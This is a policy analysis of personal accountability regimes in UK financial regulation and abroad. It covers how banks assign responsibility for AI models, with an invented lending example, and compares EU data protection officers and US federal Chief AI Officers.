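The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body, asked bank staff whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. These were ordinary employees rating their bosses, so they had less reason to overstate the regime's benefits. But the group surveyed widened over those years, and other reforms were under way.

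Other records in the evaluation are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts under its rules, and 104 about certified staff. Either senior managers behaved very well or their firms were reluctant to discipline them. The PRA called the numbers "modest" and planned to remind firms of the requirement.

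It had also never formally rejected an application for approval. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications, of which firms withdrew 98. Some of those candidates probably pulled out because they expected a refusal, which would mean that vetting had screened them out without a formal rejection, but others may have changed their minds.

*SMCR evolution and reform*, a study by the banks' trade association, UK Finance, drew on responses from more than 25 banks and almost 60 senior managers. UK Finance reported that senior figures were acting more responsibly, according to *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, an account of the results by the law firm Rahman Ravelli. A lawyer at the firm warns there against drawing major conclusions yet. The study has much the same weakness as the PRA's survey, since banks were describing their own improvement when they wanted regulators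 to trust them.

When HM Treasury called for evidence in 2023, over two-thirds of respondents said the regime had achieved its original aims. They credited it with clearer responsibilities and more orderly handovers. Several thought it had helped the authorities manage the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. However, over half named ways it might make the UK less competitive, mostly through slow approvals and paperwork.

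Firms have several reasons to praise the principle of an accountability regime while complaining about its details. They have already paid to set it up, high standards help to sell London as a financial centre, and a respondent who wants lighter rules sounds more reasonable after endorsing the aim. In 2023, however, several respondents worried that enforcement was so rare that some senior managers no longer expected a breach to have consequences, and a few asked the regulators to bring more cases. These comments deserve more weight than the general approval, because industry respondents rarely ask for more enforcement against their own industry.

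The 58 responses to the Treasury's 2025 consultation add little on this question because the Treasury asked mainly how to make the regime cheaper and more flexible. It took for granted that the regime had raised standards, citing the 2023 responses and the number of countries that had copied the regime.

### What academic studies have found

Academic researchers have less reason to please the regulator, but most have also relied on what people tell them. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, interviewed people who had implemented the regime or were subject to it. The interviewees all seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about culture and professionalism. They thought firms had gone "into over-drive" in 2016 but that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere.

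*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports that some interviewees saw more conscientious decisions under the regime, while others saw managers who "lawyer up" and avoid risk. Employers also feared being sued over negative comments in the mandatory references, so some wrote vague ones that gave the next employer little information.

The regime affected hiring less than many people had predicted. As it began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* described firms trying to "juniorise" posts so that their holders would fall outside it. A source told the paper that regulators were pushing back and the practice was not widespread. Four years later, 83% of the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had not caused them trouble in filling senior posts, though a few thought fewer people were willing to become non-executive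 directors. Hickman and Brener likewise heard that some candidates had been put off, but not that firms had to pay "danger money" to fill posts. None of this research could easily count people who never applied.

Kokkinis and Keller (2026) are more pessimistic in *Organisational culture in UK finance at a crossroads*. They held 29 interviews between July 2022 and October 2023, mostly with current or former senior staff at financial firms. Nearly all interviewees said power was concentrated among chief executives, top managers and the people who brought in the most money. A senior lawyer at a large bank said that its biggest earners behaved appallingly and kept their jobs "at any price". Another interviewee had seen firms apply different rules to junior and senior staff, and treat breaches by senior staff as "fine". Several complained that independent directors seldom challenged executives.

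The interviews were about culture in general, so they cannot show what the regime changed. Twelve of the 29 interviewees worked outside mainstream financial firms and tended to be more critical, and many of the worst stories were about previous employers. Even so, interviewees still described unaccountable executives more than six years after the regime reached banks. Their accounts also suggest that the low number of disciplinary reports about senior managers may not reflect good behaviour.

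An earlier paper by Keller and Kokkinis, *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, helps to reconcile these findings. They argue that the regime can help supervisors see the outer layer of a firm's culture, which is its visible behaviour and routines. Responsibilities maps and handover notes belong to that layer. Better documents may not change people's deeper assumptions about whom the rules really apply to.

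The most relevant study of a foreign regime is *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023), which combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations covered by Australia's Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR). They concluded that executives felt more accountable and had become more diligent, relying more on slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking. This fits earlier laboratory experiments on accountability. In slides on the research, Sheedy describes confidential interviews with executives in risk, compliance and assurance, who see a lot of how other executives behave but also gain influence when a bank takes accountability seriously. The study had no comparison group of banks without the regime.

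A quasi-experimental study could test whether naming individuals changed conduct in finance. Such a study compares groups that a policy affected at different times, or to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The UK regime should have been well suited to this method, because it reached banks, insurers and other financial firms in different years. Researchers could test whether customer complaints, regulatory breaches or risky lending fell at banks after 2016 compared with firms the regime did not yet cover. They could also compare firms just above and just below the size at which the heavier, Enhanced version applies.

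There is very little work of this kind on the modern regimes. *Destructive Interference?* (Plunkett, 2023), a student dissertation, comes closest. It examined how major announcements of banking regulation affected the share prices of large Australian banks and the cost of insuring their debt against default. Such a study can show what investors expected a rule to do to a bank's value and stability, but not whether executives later treated customers better. Historians have done more work on bankers who were personally liable for their banks' debts, but those bankers stood to lose far more than a senior manager does today.

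The gap is partly due to real difficulties. Researchers see only detected misconduct, and a regime that makes managers look harder for misconduct may raise the number of reported breaches while reducing the true number. UK banks were also adapting to several other post-crisis reforms in the same years, and the pandemic began three months after the largest group of firms joined the regime. Still, regulators could have planned the staged introduction as a test and collected comparable data beforehand.

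### How other countries built their schemes

Several countries have adopted their own versions, with different answers to the same practical questions.

| Scheme | Who approves the person? | Can people share a duty? | Can an individual be fined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Senior Managers Regime | The regulator, before appointment | Only in limited circumstances | Yes, without limit |
| Australia: BEAR, then FAR | The firm chooses, and the regulator registers the person | Yes, and all who share it are accountable | Not for breaching their own duties under the scheme |
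| Hong Kong: managers-in-charge | Mostly the firm, but the regulator approves those in charge of overall management and key business lines | Yes | Yes, under older law |
| Singapore: guidelines | Mostly the firm, with regulatory approval for some top posts under other laws | Yes, if the division is clear | Not under the guidelines |
| Ireland: SEAR | The central bank, before appointment | Rarely, for example in a job share | Yes, up to €1 million |

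Australia applied BEAR to its largest banks in 2018 and to smaller ones a year later. The Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in finance, then recommended extending it, according to Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*. The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) replaced BEAR for banks in March 2024 and expanded to insurers and pension funds a year later.

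Australia's approach to shared duties is an alternative to the British one. Two managers can share a duty but are jointly accountable for it, so neither can escape accountability by blaming the other. This suits work that two departments run together, although it may be harder to say afterwards what each manager should have done.

Australian regulators can disqualify executives, and firms must withhold deferred pay from those who breach their duties. An early proposal for FAR would have added fines for those breaches, but under the final law an executive can face a civil penalty only for helping the firm break its own obligations. The best-known BEAR investigation, into the bank Westpac after serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, ended in 2021 without action under the regime.

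In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission introduced its managers-in-charge scheme for securities firms in 2017. A firm must name at least one person for each of eight core functions, such as risk management, compliance and information technology. The scheme created no new offences or penalties, but it gave the commission a record of who was in charge of each function. The commission has since used its existing powers to discipline some people who held these posts. Some respondents to the UK Treasury's 2023 call for evidence wanted the UK to copy the scheme because they saw it as less burdensome.

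Singapore's guidelines, which took effect in 2021, are even less strict. They describe outcomes, such as clear responsibilities for senior managers, and let each firm decide how to achieve them. A breach is not an offence, although the Monetary Authority of Singapore can take it into account when it assesses a firm. When the authority punished individuals in 2025 over a large money-laundering case, it had to use other laws. Singapore's approach costs firms less and may be enough where executives already listen closely to their regulator, but it would probably have little effect on a company willing to displease its regulator.

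Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) is the closest to the British model. PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a comparison for the Swiss finance ministry, dates the Irish framework to 2023 and lists banks, insurers and investment firms as covered. The duties applied to executives from July 2024 and to non-executive directors a year later. The same legislation allows the central bank to act against individuals for breaching their own duties. Previously, it generally had to prove a breach by the firm before it could punish an individual for taking part in it. The regime is too new to have much of a record, since an investigation as long as Staley's second case would still have years to run.

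### Deterrence or a lack of teeth?

When Staley was still the only person to have been punished under the UK regime, the Law Gazette's *The low down* asked whether the deterrent had worked or whether misdeeds were going unpunished. Deterrence is a plausible explanation, since a rule that everyone obeys produces no prosecutions. The PRA has also always intended to use the regime mainly in supervision, with enforcement in reserve. If a supervisor can get a named executive to fix a problem early, there may be nothing left to investigate.

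Financial firms still break rules. Linklaters put the FCA's financial penalties at £186.4 million in 2024/25 and £129.0 million in 2025/26. Many of these penalties were for conduct years earlier, some fell on individuals, and a firm can break a rule even though its managers took reasonable steps. But most serious failures at a firm covered by the regime fall within some senior manager's area of responsibility, so if deterrence explained the shortage of cases against individuals, one would expect fewer cases against firms too.

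Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged the regime fit for purpose in principle but falling short in practice. "Toothless" is too strong, though, because Staley lost his career in finance, and Australian executives reported taking more care under a regime that could not fine them for neglecting their duties. Fear of a fine was probably not the main reason for that change. A clear record of who is accountable for what, the possible loss of a job or deferred pay, and difficult questions from a supervisor may explain much of it.

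Those pressures depend on executives believing that the regulator is still watching. The later interviews by Hickman and Brener suggest that a shortage of cases matters chiefly because it signals how seriously the regulator takes the regime. The signal from the UK so far is uneven. Senior managers have good reason to fear misleading the FCA, but very few people have been punished for neglecting a risk without any dishonesty.

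## Who answers for AI inside a bank today?

UK banks already have named people who answer for AI, because the Senior Managers Regime covers a bank's regulated business whatever technology it uses. But the regulators have not created a senior post or a prescribed responsibility specifically for AI. They rely on general rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's list of these includes the regime itself, rules on outsourcing and on managing model risk, and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In June 2026 the trade publication FOW (2026) quoted an FCA blog post saying that the regulator was "not going to introduce new regulations for AI".

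### A lending model with four owners

In a bank, AI usually falls under several senior managers. The holder of the chief operations function runs internal operations and technology. The chief risk officer oversees the controls on the bank's risks, including errors in its models. The head of the business line that uses the model is responsible for what it does to customers. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* reports that in 2024 both regulators considered the senior managers regime enough to ensure accountability for AI. Most smaller firms have no chief operations or chief risk function, so responsibility for AI falls to whichever director runs the business that uses it.

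Suppose Calder Bank, the invented lender whose payment checks failed, also makes personal loans. It buys a model that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to repay, and it automatically refuses anyone below 60. In March the supplier updates the model, which now marks people down more heavily for gaps in employment. Calder used to refuse 20 in every 100 applicants who had recently taken time off to care for a child, and it now refuses 35. Most of those refused are women, and they would have repaid as reliably as the people Calder accepts.

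The bank may not notice for a long time that its lending model is wrongly refusing people. It usually tests the model by checking whether borrowers repay, and the people it refused have no loans to repay. Someone has to compare refusal rates between groups and ask why they changed.

| Senior manager | Answers for | What the FCA might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Head of consumer lending | Who gets a loan, and on what terms | Did you compare refusal rates between groups of applicants? |
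| Chief operating officer | Buying, installing and updating the software | Who checked the March update before it went live? |
| Chief risk officer | Independent checks on the bank's models | Did your team test for unfair treatment as well as bad debts? |
| Head of compliance | Monitoring whether the bank follows the rules | Did you check how lending applied the Consumer Duty to the model? |

If Calder broke a rule, it was most likely the Consumer Duty. Linklaters suggest the Duty could lead firms to make sure their AI does not discriminate against vulnerable customers or people with protected characteristics, such as sex or race. A higher refusal rate for one group is a reason to investigate but does not prove a breach, because a lender can have good grounds for the difference, though Calder would struggle to find any here.

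The head of lending and the chief operating officer could then blame each other, and they and the chief risk officer may all be telling the truth. The head of lending says that she sets lending policy, that the policy did not change in March, and that she relied on the technology department to tell her if the software did. The chief operating officer says that the update installed correctly, that the software ran exactly as the supplier intended, and that deciding which applicants deserve a loan is not a technology question. The chief risk officer says that her team tested the model in January, before the update, and that nobody asked them to test it again.

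The FCA could pursue more than one of the three executives, so the head of lending cannot escape liability merely by showing that the chief operating officer was also at fault. But if no statement of responsibilities mentions supplier updates, the FCA might be unable to prove that any of them was responsible for checking the new version, and its case could fail against all three.

Calder could have closed this gap by adding one sentence to someone's statement, making that person responsible for testing every change to a lending model before the bank uses it, including changes made by the supplier. This would not have required permission from the regulators or a new rule about AI. But banks may not notice that a responsibility like this is missing until something has gone wrong.

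### Should one person answer for all of a bank's AI?

In October 2022 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper on AI and machine learning. In it, they asked whether to create a separate prescribed responsibility for AI.

Making one executive responsible for AI would have some clear advantages. That person would have to know where the bank uses AI, which many large organisations find surprisingly hard to establish. Supervisors would have one person to call. A problem like Calder's March update would be less likely to be missed between departments, because the same executive would be responsible for the rules on updates throughout the bank.

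The regulators published a summary of the 54 responses in October 2023. Most respondents opposed the idea because they thought that existing senior managers already had the relevant responsibilities, and that a large firm uses AI in too many ways for one person to oversee them all. The same bank may use it to detect fraud, answer customers' questions, price loans and write software. An executive responsible for all of that would either need authority over most of the bank or sign off work they did not control. Business heads might also treat AI as that executive's problem. The head of lending should care whether her model is fair, but she may care less if a colleague has "AI" in his statement of responsibilities.

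Defining AI would also have been difficult. Banks have scored loan applications with statistical models for decades, and there is no obvious point at which such a model becomes AI. A narrow definition would give banks a reason to relabel their systems, and a broad one would cover many spreadsheets.

The regulators did not create the responsibility. Their 2023 summary gave no formal reason because it made no policy proposals, but they later said that the regime already covers AI, which is much the same answer the respondents gave. Some of those respondents had an interest in the outcome because they would have had to find an executive willing to take the job.

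The regulators could have made AI a prescribed responsibility even though it is spread widely across a bank. They did this for financial crime, which also runs through every part of a bank. Nair, Calder's head of compliance, holds the financial crime responsibility without running the branches or the payments system. She is responsible for the bank's policies and procedures, while other managers remain responsible for following them.

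The PRA has done something similar for models in general. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for managing model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions from models that are wrong or misused. People who build and use models keep their own responsibilities. This makes one person at each of the largest banks responsible for testing standards across models, without requiring anyone to decide what counts as AI. It does not help at other firms, and a team that mainly checks whether models predict losses accurately could still miss unfairness to customers.

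### Parliament asks for guidance

By 2026 the main complaint was that managers did not know what the existing standard required of them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, took this up in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. The committee thought the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to firms' use of AI, but did not ask for a new senior post.

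*AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, describes why reasonable steps are hard to define for AI. A bank may rely on a model that changes every week, contains parts the bank does not control and behaves differently when new data arrives. FD Capital also notes that no enforcement case has set a precedent.

Firms wanted clarity but disagreed on its form. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, reported that some of its members wanted worked examples, especially for cases involving complicated supply chains and technology companies the FCA does not regulate. Others wanted the FCA to add nothing unless it had evidence of a specific problem. Their caution makes some sense, since a firm that departs from an official example may later have to explain why.

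### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework was sound and that the FCA should adapt it, not replace it. No firm had argued for changing the accountability model in the Senior Managers Regime. This is some evidence in the model's favour, since firms complain so much about the regime's cost, although they may also have feared that any replacement would be stricter.

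Mills assessed each set of rules against five levels of autonomy, defined by what the human still does:

1. The human uses AI as a tool.
2. The human and the AI work together.
3. The AI recommends and the human decides.
4. The AI prepares an action and the human authorises it.
5. The AI acts within set limits and the human monitors the results.

He judged that the Senior Managers Regime works well up to level 3, as long as people can challenge what the AI recommends. Oversight becomes harder at level 4, because an employee who authorises 400 decisions a day probably doesn't examine many of them. At level 5, the regulator can still see from the paperwork who is accountable, but that person may struggle to show that anyone meaningfully controlled the system.

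Autonomy is only part of the difficulty. Calder's lending model already operates at level 5, because it rejects applicants without human approval, and banks were using simple scorecards in this way long before modern AI. A manager could read the scorecard, see how many points each answer earned and know that the scoring would stay the same until somebody changed it. Mills also mentions opacity and model drift, the change in a model's performance over time, and these may matter more than whether a person makes the final decision. A level 4 system that nobody understands could be harder to supervise than a level 5 system with ten published rules.

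Mills wanted the FCA to clarify how senior managers can show they have taken reasonable steps, and to expect more of firms. He wanted firms to keep testing a system once it is in use and to have controls that detect when it moves outside its expected limits. For Calder, this could mean repeating its fairness tests after every update, checking refusal rates by group each week and switching back to the old version if those rates jump. Mills thought better tools for checking models, and less opaque models in future, could make this work easier.

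Mills also suggested that personal accountability could discourage firms in a technological arms race, in banking or elsewhere, from pursuing "growth at all costs" and treating regulatory penalties as one more expense. His argument applies to AI the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' case against relying on corporate fines. He presented this deterrent effect as a possibility and offered no evidence that it had happened.

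In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman told clients to expect clarification for autonomous AI but no change to the regime.

### The guidance of October 2026

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, within the committee's deadline. It consists of examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and the programmes in which it helps firms test AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, published by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), identifies three subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running). Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show evidence.

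Examples of this kind are not binding, but Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, had predicted in June that they would influence the questions supervisors ask and become a reference point for boards. An executive who followed a practice after the FCA had publicly described it as poor would have trouble arguing that it was reasonable.

David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint is plausible, though it needs some discounting because lawyers gain from both uncertainty and alarm. A list of examples can show Calder's head of lending that she should test for unfair outcomes, but it is less likely to settle how large a difference in refusal rates should make her stop using the model, because that depends on the product and on how many people are affected.

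According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expected more supervision and enforcement over AI failings that the FCA had found at more than 200 firms. A decision against a senior manager in one of those cases would probably do more to define reasonable steps than more guidance would.

In November the FCA added a page on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, because some of them want to offer financial products through agents.

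### Buying a model and building one

Banks build many of their own fraud and lending models. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024, firms reported that about a third of their uses of AI came from third parties, up from 17% two years earlier. But banks depend heavily on outside suppliers for the most capable general-purpose models. Firms told Mills that they relied on a core group of US models and a handful of large cloud companies. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA saw a risk in this dependence.

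A bank's senior manager remains accountable when an outside supplier provides the model. The chief operating officer at Calder cannot defend himself by saying the supplier wrote the update. He could have insisted on advance notice of changes, tested the new version on past applications or kept the old version until testing was finished. If the supplier refused all of this, Calder could have bought a different model or gone without one.

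The bank executive responsible for AI cannot decide what data the supplier trains on, which abilities the model acquires or whether the supplier releases it to the public. If the supplier carries out no regulated financial activity, the FCA does not approve its executives and none of them has a statement of responsibilities. HM Treasury can designate an important supplier as a critical third party, which brings its services to the financial sector under the regulators' oversight. That oversight is meant to stop a failure at the supplier from disrupting the financial system, not to determine whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

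The harms differ as well. Calder can find, reconsider and compensate the applicants it wrongly refused. Its managers also control the main cause of the harm, the bank's decision to act on the score. If a general-purpose model has a dangerous ability, even a careful bank can prevent misuse only on its own systems, and the model's other customers may be less careful.

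## What have data protection officers and Chief AI Officers achieved?

Outside finance, two sets of rules already require organisations to name someone to oversee data protection or AI. EU law has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer since 2018, and the White House has required US government agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers since 2024. Both have produced better records and given regulators or budget officials someone to call. There is much less evidence that they have prevented harm. Many appointees also have another job, and neither set of rules penalises a named person who neglects the risk.

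### An adviser whom the company may not punish

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. Under Article 37, public authorities, except courts when judging cases, must appoint a data protection officer. The same rule applies to any organisation whose core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale, as an advertising network does, or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as medical or criminal records. The officer must know data protection law well but can be an outside contractor. A group of companies can share one officer.

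Article 38 protects the officer's independence. The employer must involve the officer in good time in every data protection issue and provide the resources the job needs. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

Under Article 39, the data protection officer informs and advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies, advises on risk assessments when asked, and deals with the regulator. The article does not give the officer the power to stop a project.

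Suppose Calder, a UK bank, wants to use customers' location histories in its lending model. Its data protection officer tells the board that the plan is probably unlawful, but the board goes ahead. The regulator later agrees with the officer and fines the bank. The officer pays nothing because she did what the GDPR required of her (the UK kept these rules after leaving the EU). *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes the officer as a means for an organization to monitor itself, with no responsibility for data protection.

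A company that mistreats its data protection officer can be fined. The maximum for violating Articles 37 to 39 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Data Protection Board's *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The board brings together the national data protection authorities. An employer can still remove an officer who does the job badly, and Article 38 would not protect one who concealed a data breach, the kind of conduct for which US prosecutors have pursued a company security chief.

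### Who is independent enough?

A data protection officer may do other work if it does not create a conflict of interest. The leading case on this involved the German chipmaker X-FAB. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023) describes how the chair of X-FAB's works council, which represents the staff, also became data protection officer for several companies in the group in 2015. X-FAB later removed him as officer, arguing that the two jobs conflicted, and he sued.

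The EU's Court of Justice ruled on conflicts of interest in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), at the request of the German Federal Labour Court. According to Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*, a data protection officer cannot hold another role that involves deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works. The German court then upheld the removal of the officer, who also chaired the works council. A works council decides what employee data to request and how to use it, so he would have been checking his own decisions.

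This test excludes most of the people with real power over data. A chief executive or head of marketing will usually fail it, because deciding what to do with customers' data is part of the job. Keeping the officer independent therefore leaves the officer with less authority.

National authorities have fined companies whose data protection officers had conflicts of interest. In April 2020 the Belgian authority fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran its compliance, risk management and audit departments. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a €525,000 fine against a company whose officer was also managing director of two firms that processed data for it. The company had not fixed the problem after a warning the year before.

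### What 17,490 replies showed

In 2023, twenty-five data protection authorities, most of them using questionnaires, examined how data protection officers were working in practice. They approached nearly 62,000 organisations and officers, and 17,490 replied. As in the PRA's survey of banks, most respondents were assessing themselves, with 15,108 replies from organisations describing their own compliance and only 2,382 from officers.

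In the median country, 46% of data protection officers worked full time in the role and 34% served more than one organisation. Authorities also reported that officers had too few staff and lacked deputies, and that some outside officers had more clients than they could properly serve. Averaged across countries, about a fifth of respondents had made the officer responsible for whether data processing was lawful, although these officers lacked the power to control it. The GDPR leaves responsibility for lawfulness with the organisation.

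Officers' access to top management was uneven. Article 38 requires them to report to the highest level of management, but in four countries at least 30% of respondents said they did not expect their officer to do so at all. When asked how often officers report, respondents most commonly answered once or twice a year.

At most 4.35% of respondents in any country said that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. But employers supplied most of these answers too, and the EDPB pointed out that an officer with a conflict of interest may give the employer little reason to retaliate. Respondents in Ireland, Latvia, Malta and the EU's own institutions said that their organisations generally followed their officers' advice, which suggests that most officers there had real influence.

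The survey covered how officers work and did not measure whether their employers misused less data as a result. An organisation can have an officer and get little benefit. In 2022 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over an unlawful list of people it suspected of fraud. Part of the fine was because the administration waited more than a year to ask its officer's advice on the list's risks, a delay that meant the officer's independence did not help the people on it.

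### Chief AI Officers in the US government

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, created a post with more authority. OMB's memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave each agency 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would "bear primary responsibility" on behalf of the agency's head for carrying out the memorandum. The officer had to compile a yearly public inventory of the agency's uses of AI and run a programme to manage the risks. At the 24 largest agencies, the officer also had to serve as vice-chair of an AI board chaired by the agency's deputy head.

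By December 2024 agencies had to apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, to AI that could affect people's safety or rights, or stop using it. OMB listed uses that it presumed to be risky. Only the Chief AI Officer could decide, after a written risk assessment, that a listed use was harmless in a particular case, and could not delegate that decision. The officer could also waive individual safeguards. These powers resemble a prescribed responsibility under the UK regime, because an investigator would know who had granted an exemption and on what grounds. But OMB attached no personal penalty to granting a bad exemption. The rules also did not cover AI in national security systems.

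The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept the officers, the boards, the inventories and most of the safeguards, which now apply to a single category of "high-impact" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much had survived, but the officer's own job changed more than that title implies.

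| | 2024 memorandum | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a use presumed risky is not? | Only the Chief AI Officer | Another suitable official, who must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Who can waive a safeguard? | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer |
| Must AI be a primary part of the job at the largest agencies? | Yes | No |
| Must the agency publish its waivers? | Yes, in summary | Yes, in summary |

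M-25-21 also lets officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI system, and OMB encourages agencies to give that decision to whoever is accountable for the results of the programme that uses it. This principle is sensible, and it is why Calder's head of lending should answer for the lending model. But the Chief AI Officer must now "champion" the agency's AI goals, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The person who promotes AI in an agency can therefore also waive the safeguards on it. European regulators would probably call that a conflict of interest in a data protection officer.

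### Second jobs and empty chairs

Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, looked for Chief AI Officers at 266 federal agencies in October 2024. They found public announcements of one at 80 agencies, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of those 80 officers, 71 (89%) held another post, most often chief information officer. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress to fund the officer's work requested $270,000 on average. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its combined digital and AI office.

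Some officers told the researchers that combining posts was practical, especially in small agencies with little AI to oversee. Officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time post, because questions from Congress and the press alone could take up much of their time. One interviewee thought the officers' council knew too little about AI.

Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science, and he left in early 2025. As of 19 October 2026, GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed the post as "Unknown" at the Justice Department and five other agencies, including Energy and Homeland Security. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order substituted for AI.) Some of those agencies may have an officer whom the trade publication could not find.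 But a member of the public with a complaint has little chance of finding out who is accountable if a reporter who covers the subject can't.

### What the inventories reveal

The mandates improved reporting. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 35 largest agencies had published plans for complying with the 2024 memorandum or stated that they used no AI it covered, whereas only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans required by a 2019 order. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checked 13 early requirements on AI management and hiring and judged all 13 fully implemented. Standards then slipped a little. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found roughly 20 compliance plans across 22 agencies after the September 2025 deadline.

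The inventories of federal AI systems are the most useful result. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 41 agencies reported 3,611 AI systems for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Nearly half of the high-impact systems, 215, were at Veterans Affairs, which has only an acting Chief AI Officer (Government Executive, 2026).

For each of the main safeguards, such as testing and a way to appeal, about seven in ten agencies entered nothing. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the safeguard, and agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. But the officers were responsible for tracking compliance, and outsiders still could not tell which systems were safe to rely on. The totals also depend on how thoroughly agencies look for AI uses. NASA's count rose by about 2,260% in a year, to 425, and a Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the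 government-wide increase probably reflected better reporting, more use and NASA's own increase.

Waivers would be a better test of the officers, since each one records a decision an officer made personally. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to supply information about their waivers, but OMB does not appear to have published a total. Without one, it is hard to know whether officers refuse many requests or approve almost all of them.

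### A title anyone can give

Companies have adopted the title of Chief AI Officer without any law requiring it. BSI (2026), the British standards body, counted more than 20,000 executive job titles on LinkedIn that include AI, yet found that responsibility for AI was still scattered within most organisations. It concluded that the power and resources behind a post matter more than its name. BSI sells certification in AI management, so it benefits when companies worry about this, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. The title alone does not commit a company to anything, because the company can write and change the job description as it likes and can dismiss the holder for objecting to a product.

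Other governments have mostly asked for less than personal accountability. Australia told its agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* reported that most agencies looked likely to add the duties to an existing job. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but the company is responsible for that representative's failures. The representative gives officials someone to contact, as New York's contact-person rule does.

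China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which also applies to AI companies, is the clearest case of a law that exposes a named person to penalties. A company that handles enough people's data must appoint an officer to supervise how it does so and give the authorities that person's name. For serious breaches, the authorities can fine the individuals directly responsible up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and bar them from senior posts. In July 2022 Chinese regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over 8 billion yuan under this and two other laws. They also fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each, a trivial sum for executives that wealthy.

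### Adviser or owner

A data protection officer can criticise a project without risking her job but cannot stop it, while a senior manager at a UK bank has authority over the project and can lose a career for failing to control it. Both arrangements assign blame to the people who have the power to make decisions. If a regulator fined advisers for decisions they had opposed, it would encourage them to object to everything and give companies a convenient scapegoat. If nobody could instruct or dismiss the executive responsible for a project, that executive would be hard to remove after a serious mistake.

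The federal Chief AI Officer makes decisions about AI safeguards, including whether to waive them, but OMB provides no penalty for a reckless waiver and no special protection for an officer who refuses one. An ambitious officer under pressure to adopt AI quickly therefore has more to fear from refusing a waiver than from granting one.

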